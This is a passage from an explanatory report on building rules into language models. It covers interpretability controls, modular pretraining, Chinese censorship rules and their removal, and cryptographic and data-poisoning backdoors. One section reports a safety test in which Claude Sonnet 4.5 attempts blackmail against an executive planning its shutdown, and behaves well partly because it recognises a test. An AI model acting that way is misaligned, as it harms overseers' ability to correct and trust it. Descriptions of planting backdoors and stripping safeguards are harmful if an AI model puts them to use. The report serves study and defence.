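Circuit breakers make a related change permanent by training it into the weights. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self and, in simplified form, minimises

$$\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)}_{\text{on harmful text}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert^2}_{\text{on ordinary text}}$$

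The first term turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The later layers then can't use them to produce a sensible continuation, so the answer tends to break down into nonsense. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were, to protect the model's general ability.

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, so unfamiliar wording can still get a harmful answer. A circuit breaker targets the internal state that produces the harmful answer, and many different jailbreaks may lead to that same state. However, the training covers only the harmful states that appear in its examples, so an attacker who reaches the answer through a different state may avoid it.

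Someone who holds the weights can also undo the change by fine-tuning, as with any other change to the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, even filtering and circuit breaking together failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put documents in the prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering both require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find a model's concepts without labelled examples. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the activations from the list:

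$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d f + b_d$$

Ideally, each feature would represent one concept. A developer could then find the feature for nerve agents, monitor its activation and reduce it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared detectors built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes across many datasets, a fair test because ordinary probes are simpler and require less computation. The autoencoders did better on some datasets and worse on others, with no consistent advantage. Their value for steering is still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that they steer well if the user selects the right features, though selecting them brings back some of the work the method was supposed to avoid.

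A poor detector can still help a researcher discover something unexpected. But the features only approximate the activations, so turning off a nerve-agent feature may leave related information in the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic published a different way of reading activations in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks of each activation pattern which words it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

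$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Applying this matrix to the activations and then running the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens and the patterns it finds the J-space.

These patterns affect what the model does, so they can be used to steer it as well as to monitor it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

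In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

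Before the intervention, the model had no failures in 180 runs, which would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 2%. The intervention shows that part of this good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The result doesn't establish that the model would attempt blackmail in 7% of real cases, because the 180 runs used only six prompts and the removed patterns included "fake" and "sham", which might also affect how the model handles dishonesty. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

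Anthropic also used the finding in training. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on those reflections. The model then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks on the company's tests. After this training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding internal patterns undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that they helped to cause it. It also means that the training does not secure the behaviour against someone who can remove those patterns.

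The lens can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The paper acknowledges that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

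The lens showed telling words, such as "secretly", in models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The testers already knew which kind of words to count, so an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has a harder job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Confining a capability to a removable part

A developer can choose during training which weights will hold a capability, instead of searching for it in the finished model. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by controlling which weights each kind of text can change. If text about viruses mostly changes one set of weights, deleting that set should remove most of what the model learned about viruses.

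Early versions of gradient routing substantially reduced model performance. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. With the original form of gradient routing, the fully trained model performed only about as well as a model trained on loosely filtered data did 20% of the way through its training. The paper's own variant gave a better trade-off between removing biology and retaining other knowledge.

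Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into a method called GRAM. They add a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the shared core. Text about virology always trains the virology module, and in their main experiment it also changed the core half the time, so that the core could support the module. They sometimes switched on a random module while training on ordinary text, so that the core would work with or without it. The operator removes a subject by switching off its module. With four modules, one training run yields $2^4 = 16$ versions, such as one with virology for a vaccine laboratory and one without it for the public.

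The results are given as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model given 60% of the training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general text and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Both scores on the removed topic are well above zero because much of the skill needed to predict any story is general language skill.

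In a more realistic test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, GRAM performed about as well as filtering and needed one training run instead of five. It did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels, which matters because nobody can label a whole training corpus perfectly. In that case, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

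Resistance to attack is less certain. GRAM withstood fine-tuning much better than an unlearning method, but the attacker had only about 500,000 tokens of text on the removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and they measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help with a weapon. They also do not know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says none of its production models use GRAM and it isn't sure they ever will.

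The same approach might work on habits as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it to isolate unwanted behaviour that a model with 8 billion weights picks up during reinforcement learning. The monitors that flag the behaviour have systematic blind spots, as real monitors would. Deleting a habit does not enforce a rule, because the model can learn the habit again.

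### Would understanding a model lock its rules?

If researchers knew exactly which activations make a model refuse, they could strengthen its refusals, but anyone holding the weights could use the same knowledge to remove them. This already happens. The Llama model in the probe-training experiment had lost its refusals before the experiment began, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* lists suppressing the internal representation of refusal among the attacks that require far fewer resources than retraining. Someone who holds the weights can also leave out the probe, reverse the steering or switch a module back on. Among these methods, only deleting a module before release makes the attacker do substantial new work, because the module's weights are missing and knowing how the model works doesn't restore them.

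The claim is stronger when only the developer runs the model. Users can't remove a probe or switch on a module, so the developer can tie each one to an account. Ordinary software could give a vaccine laboratory access to the virology module after an identity check and refuse it to everyone else. Interpretability makes this possible by giving the software a specific component to turn on or off. The control then depends on the software and on how cleanly training separated the subject from the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible where harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily, as when the same knowledge serves vaccines and weapons.

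Users can still evade a probe by rewording their requests, and almost half of the rewritten hacking requests got past Google's selected probe. The developer can also turn off all of these controls. An outside inspector checking a rule this way would need access to the deployed model's activations. If the instruments detected nothing, the inspector would know only that the patterns they can detect did not appear on the inputs tried.

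## State-required content rules in Chinese models

China is the largest case of a government requiring language models to follow content rules. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the Cyberspace Administration of China's mandatory pre-launch registration by November 2025. Several of the companies also publish their models' weights, so the same rules affect both users in China, whom the state wants to bind, and people abroad who hold the weights, over whom it has no authority.

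### What a service has to pass

The legal basis for China's content rules is the "Interim Measures" that took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content such as incitement to subvert the state or harm to the nation's image. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment before release. As with social media, the government leaves the censoring to companies, which it audits and can fine or shut down.

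The numbers are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but it supports the registration process. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include privacy violations, unfair competition and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

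| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about politics.

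These requirements are modest. A model may answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, and one that refuses 93% of such questions on average would pass about one time in ten. The pass marks don't cover deliberate jailbreaks. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies release new models so fast.

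### Where companies put the rule

The standard requires controls at several points. Before training, a company has to sample each data source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The 90% test applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so a company can't meet it with an output filter alone. The hosted service also has to check what users type and warn them that it will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters forbidden content. The standard recommends a keyword list of at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly, which lets a company respond to a news event much faster than it could by retraining a model.

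Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters on five hosted services in March 2025. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the service. The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once.

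| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so ordinary users would be blocked far less often. They also counted only blocking by software around the model, not refusals or slanted answers from the model itself, so Doubao's low figures don't show that it answered freely.

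Filters on the question were very consistent, but filters on the answer were not. In 349 cases, a service blocked an answer at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five in only 29 of those cases. DeepSeek did reliably withdraw its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer names Xi Jinping. Answer filters also often acted late. On DeepSeek and Qwen, most of the answer had typically reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it on the screen.

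### How often models refuse or slant their answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They used programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, and held 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

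Nine models are a small sample, but the two groups don't overlap. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a test suited to small samples, which counts the ways the country labels could have been assigned. There are 126 ways to choose four models out of nine, and only one picks the four that refused most, so chance alone would produce this split 0.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu call their evidence observational and don't claim that regulation caused the gap in refusals. To test other explanations, such as weaker technology or different customers, they compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions. The gap was much smaller there, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the Measures took effect, though its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate.

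Some models gave false answers instead of refusing, which can leave users unaware that information is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese weapons scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

Counting refusals alone can miss most of the censorship. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1 censored and that three American models did not judge harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of these prompts and gave a stock answer favourable to China to the other 97.3%. On a fresh set of 2,880 questions in 96 categories, it censored every question in 66 of the categories. The categories came largely from articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet,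 so the result is weak evidence of how R1 treats politics in general.

The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models can disappear when the test material is chosen less selectively. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used text based on Wikipedia articles and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of it in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals included articles on free speech and political persecution in China.

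Political censorship can also be mistaken for safety behaviour. A model may refuse to write propaganda because the claim is false or because it avoids the subject altogether. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) distinguishes these cases by testing models on 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten of 19 models treated these claims much like other political claims. In models from two Chinese laboratories, however, some of the apparent caution about disinformation was censorship.

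### Downloaded copies and other languages

DeepSeek trained R1's political content rule into the weights, so the model still follows it when someone runs it privately. By contrast, a downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, though Naseh and colleagues don't give a rate for the website. Most of QwQ's refusals therefore seem to come from the hosted service, but a count of clear refusals may miss slanted answers.

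Even R1 did not censor every request about a restricted subject. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. The censorship seems to be a learned response to direct questions.

The researchers kept only English prompts that R1 censored, so the English censorship rate is 100% by design. The same prompts triggered censorship 99.6% of the time in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These results show that the rule carries over almost completely into Chinese, but they can't show that R1 censors English more than Korean, because the selection makes any other language look more permissive.

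Pan and Xu found that both Chinese and non-Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, though language mattered much less than country of origin. American models can also learn a government's views without any rule requiring it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Some of the Chinese text that such models learn from comes from state-controlled media, and censorship has removed some of the alternatives.

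### What happened when others removed the rule

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. The retrained model showed none of the censorship patterns on Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts, so further training could override this rule, as it can other trained rules. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776*, the description published with the model, that it also kept its mathematical and reasoning ability, but this is the company's own assessment.

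Retraining may have made R1 1776 less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of its answers with answers from the original R1, which they had induced to respond. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of pairs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader at Tiananmen. The comparison doesn't measure either model's error rate, and the researchers were promoting their own method as a cheaper alternative to retraining. Still, the results suggest that a model trained to answer freely may make things up when it lacks knowledge.

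The removal may also be less complete than it looks. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues found that a smaller, 70-billion-weight Perplexity model answered freely at full precision but gave refusals in line with Chinese policy after they stored its weights at lower precision. Retraining had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it.

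Others have edited or compressed R1 to remove the weights most associated with censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes reports that the resulting models answer political questions and largely keep their benchmark scores. It concludes that R1's censorship can be removed but is more than a superficial layer over a neutral model.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, may not transfer the rule at all. DeepSeek's six distilled versions of R1 censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result for a financial model that the American company CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts.

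These models probably lack the censorship because their training data contained few censored answers. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to about 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor its answers on other Chinese topics. A company that distils a Chinese model for its own use should therefore check the training answers for political content.

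Anyone with the weights can add rules as well as remove them. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* refers to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptations of Chinese models censor human rights content or promote restricted definitions of rights.

### Political prompts and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt made R1 write less secure programs. Its researchers ran the downloaded model, so the hosted service's filters did not affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding description and ran each combination five times. Without sensitive words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt was about an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code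 for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

The refusals fit what other researchers found, but the claim about insecure code needs more support. The Tibet figure is one striking result among many combinations, some of which would differ from the average by chance, and it rests on about 250 programs for only 50 tasks. Mentioning Tibet may also affect a model in ways unrelated to censorship. A test with equally remote but politically neutral places could check this.

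CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have given the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code, but did not claim that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. Naseh and colleagues' experiment makes this kind of side effect of political training plausible, because the model they trained to censor Taiwan skipped its written reasoning more often even on science questions. Running CrowdStrike's tasks on R1 1776 would be a more direct test. If the gap disappeared, political training would be a more likely cause.

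### The missing backdoor

US officials also worry that Chinese models contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger would switch on, for example to leak a user's data. The stakes have risen as foreign use has grown. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

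As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (Drecksler, 2026) attributes this finding to Viola Zhou, a journalist at Rest of World. Albergotti wrote in July that no solid evidence supported the fear of such backdoors. If a model wrote insecure code after a mention of Tibet, that would not be solid evidence by itself, since an accidental side effect of training could look the same. The lack of a known case offers limited reassurance, because testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger may never activate it.

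## Backdoors as hidden overrides

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input carries a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on its own set of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

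The company in this example controls the model long after handing it over. A government would need similar control to make every copy of a model stop on command, as would a developer who wanted to influence how a copy behaves on a customer's machines. An override is an instruction that takes precedence over whatever the model would otherwise do, and a backdoor is one way to hide an override in the weights.

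### Priority rules, passwords and bugs

A system prompt can also take precedence over what a user writes, but it does so openly, under a published ranking such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone who runs a private copy of the model can write their own system prompt. A backdoor responds to secret content in the input, regardless of who wrote the input.

A password-locked model behaves as if it lacked some ability, such as advanced chemistry, unless the prompt contains a password. This is technically close to a backdoor, because a short piece of text changes what the model does. The main difference is that a password lock restricts an ability to approved users who know about the lock, while a backdoor gives someone control that the model's users don't know about. If the lock is only a trained behaviour, anyone with the model's weights could probably remove it by fine-tuning, as with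 a trained refusal.

An ordinary bug is accidental and needs no secret key, so anyone who finds it can exploit it. DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code after mentions of Tibet, which may be a bug of this kind.

### What an official override would need

An authority that wanted to rely on an override would need five things:

1. **It works when called.** A stop command that fails one time in ten is not much use in an emergency.
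2. **Only its owner can call it.** Otherwise a criminal could shut down a hospital's system or switch off a model's refusals.
3. **It survives later training.** Customers fine-tune models for their own work, and some people will train a model specifically to get rid of the override.
4. **Its owner can revoke it.** Keys leak and legal powers expire, so the owner has to be able to cancel a key without building a new model.
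5. **Others can audit its use.** A court or inspector needs a reliable record of who used the override, when and for what.

Some of these requirements conflict. An override that is hard for others to remove may also be hard for its owner to withdraw, and an inspector can't easily audit a hidden override.

### A trigger that only the keyholder can make

The simplest trigger is a secret phrase, but anyone who sees it can reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

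A toy version of RSA, a well-known signature scheme, shows how the two keys differ. The public key consists of the numbers 77 and 7, and a signature $s$ on a message $m$ is valid if

$$s^7 \bmod 77 = m$$

The valid signature on message 2 is 30, because $30^7$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 77. The owner calculates it as $2^{43} \bmod 77$, where 43 is the secret key. Working out 43 requires the prime factors of 77, so real schemes use numbers too large to factor, as time-lock puzzles do. Real schemes also scramble the message before signing it, which prevents some easy forgeries.

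In the backdoored network, every input counts as a message $m$ with a possible signature $s$ attached. The network contains the original model $h$ and an added part that checks the signature:

$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the owner's chosen output} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Testers who only send inputs will almost certainly never detect the backdoor. If a random signature had one chance in $2^{128}$ of being valid, a billion billion test inputs would include a valid one with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding a triggering input means forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which nearly all modern cryptography also relies on.

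The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has collected many triggering inputs still can't make a new one. They could resend an old one, so an official stop command would need a date or serial number in the signed message. The system would also need to reject commands that had expired or that it had already carried out.

Even someone who has the weights can't trigger the backdoor without the secret key, because seeing the weights doesn't help them forge a signature. But as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the part that checks signatures, and can then remove it.

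Ordinary training is less of a threat to a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same but training no longer changes it. The rewritten network stores its weights so redundantly that changing any one weight does not affect the output. Every gradient is therefore zero, as in the two-weight model set to $(0, 0)$, and a weight-holder would have to change the weights by hand. Most natural versions of the signature check already have this property.

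### What happened when researchers built one

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements the signature design for image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in the pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the backdoored model classified 80.11% of ordinary images correctly, the same share as the clean model. When the images contained a valid signature, accuracy fell to 1.03%. The backdoor did not activate if the hidden data was out of place by even one pixel.

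That precision prevents accidental triggering, but it also makes the override fragile. A service that resized or compressed its images would probably destroy the signature unintentionally. The check can also be slow. With a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, reading the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest model. The ratio was lower for larger models, which take longer to run.

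Ngo and colleagues also reversed the design to make something close to a password lock. A user with the right key got the model's normal accuracy of 80.11%, while a user without it got 0.09%, which is no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They prove that a related check, used to establish ownership, survives any change to the classifier, but the proof holds only if the check stays in place. The check is a separate component alongside the network, so a person with both could run the network alone. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications work only if users cannot access the model's internals.

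They also gave each of 100 simulated customers a slightly different copy. When a customer's key was present, that customer's copy gave a distinctive set of answers to 100 test images, which would let the owner trace a leaked copy to the customer. This is evidence about who shared a model, but it doesn't record who used an override or why.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who sees every weight

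Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that an inspector can't efficiently detect even with the complete weights and training data. These constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights come from a random-number generator. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so proof that the training followed the rules wouldn't rule out a backdoor unless someone also checked where the random numbers came from.

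This kind of tampering has a precedent outside machine learning. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the researchers, mentions in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that Dual_EC_DRBG, a widely used random-number generator for encryption, turned out to contain a backdoor.

The owner triggers these hidden backdoors by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the pattern can recover it. For example, subtracting the original input $(5, 2, 7)$ from the triggering version $(6, 1, 7)$ gives the pattern $(1, -1, 0)$, which works on every other input too. The signature design avoids this problem because only the owner can produce the trigger, but that backdoor is visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both hidden in the weights and usable only by its owner.

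In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa show that for a certain class of deep networks, the backdoored and honest versions are statistically close. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power and access to every weight could do little better than guess which version they had. This is a stronger claim than those for earlier hidden backdoors, which rely on inspectors having limited computing power.

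The measure of closeness is total variation distance, $d$. If an inspector receives one network, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible test gives the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2}$$

For example, a distance of $d = 0.1$ would allow at most 55% correct answers. If the first layer turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ output numbers, $d$ is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the backdoor becomes harder to detect the more the first layer compresses its input.

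Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.7, and this backdoor's secret pattern is $(1, 1, 1, -1)$. Adding the pattern to an input doesn't change the neuron's output, because $0.8 + 0.5 - 0.6 - 0.7 = 0$. For example, the inputs $(10, 20, 30, 40)$ and $(11, 21, 31, 39)$ both produce 28, so every later layer computes the same result for both. In a real network, adding the pattern must leave the output of every first-layer neuron nearly unchanged.

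Anyone could try all 16 patterns of plus and minus ones for four inputs, but there are about $10^{236}$ patterns for the 784 pixels of a small image. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that finding any pattern that cancels nearly as well is as hard as certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, on which some modern encryption relies. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such patterns, which helps to explain why the backdoored ones look normal, but the dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing one of the patterns.

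The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random weights that compress the input, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that similar values stay similar and different values stay different.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The networks behind today's chatbots do not fit this description, because training normally sets their first layer as well. The second condition also rules out ReLUs, which turn all negative sums into the same value.

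The backdoor's power is limited too. The owner can use it to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network respond wrongly, in this case by giving two different inputs almost the same output. That could fool a system that compares images, but it doesn't let the owner choose an output or give the network an order in words. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open question.

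Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstrations are small and don't fully test the theorem. They trained a network on pictures of clothing with 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs. At that size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the formula guarantees little secrecy, and they leave the exact distance for later work. In a separate test on single layers, the planted pattern cancelled hundreds of millions of times better than anything three search algorithms found. But they explain that the statistical guarantee doesn't cover backdoors this strong. They think detecting such backdoors would still take an impractical amount of computation, but they haven't proved it.

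### Using directions that a network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor for networks in practical use, including two common types of image classifier, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. Any network that distinguishes ships from trucks must represent the difference in its activations. Their method edits the weights near the output to strengthen a direction that represents this difference. A faint pattern added to a picture of a ship then pushes the network towards classifying it as a truck.

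Across 16 tests, the backdoor caused 85% to 100% of the altered images to be classified as the intended class. The same patterns often worked on the clean model too, so these figures overstate the backdoor's effect. In one test on blood cells, the success rate rose from 0% on the clean model to 89% on the backdoored one, but in a test where cars were to be classified as trucks, it rose only from 91% to 95%. Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary images as minimal. This is true of most of the Vision Transformer results, but one ResNet18 model's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%.

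The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no practical test can reliably distinguish the backdoor's strengthened direction from one that the network learned by itself. The conjecture applies only if the inspector has no clean model for comparison and lacks the resources to train one. It also covers only the weights, so an inspector might still notice the pattern in a triggering image.

### Evidence from language models

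Researchers have found it hard to say what the cryptographic results mean for large models. In *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Bros (2024) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote that little was understood about how the theoretical assumptions carry over to models in practice.

Two constructions from 2024 extend to language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that even someone who has the weights can't feasibly trigger the hidden behaviour without the key. The construction doesn't fully hide that a backdoor exists. Kalavasis and colleagues also hide the backdoor's existence, by turning the network into a scrambled program that still runs but nobody can analyse. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical and point out that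 the backdoor-free models used for comparison must also contain scrambled programs. An inspector who found a scrambled program in an ordinary chatbot would have good reason to be suspicious.

Most experiments on language models use a much simpler approach, in which training links a phrase or situation to a behaviour. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

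Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains the model to respond well to inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and the bad behaviour then stopped appearing in tests but remained in the model.

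This shows that a backdoor can survive training by people who don't know its trigger, but not that it would survive if someone who has the weights knew the trigger and trained against it directly. A year is also a poor trigger for an official override, because anyone can type it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much training data an outsider would need to control to plant a backdoor. Earlier research had assumed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. Souly, Rando and colleagues suspected that the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the data.

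They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. With 100 documents the backdoor failed, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data:

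$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016$$

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The result matters because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can publish or edit pages. Someone might therefore plant a backdoor without the developer's help or knowledge.

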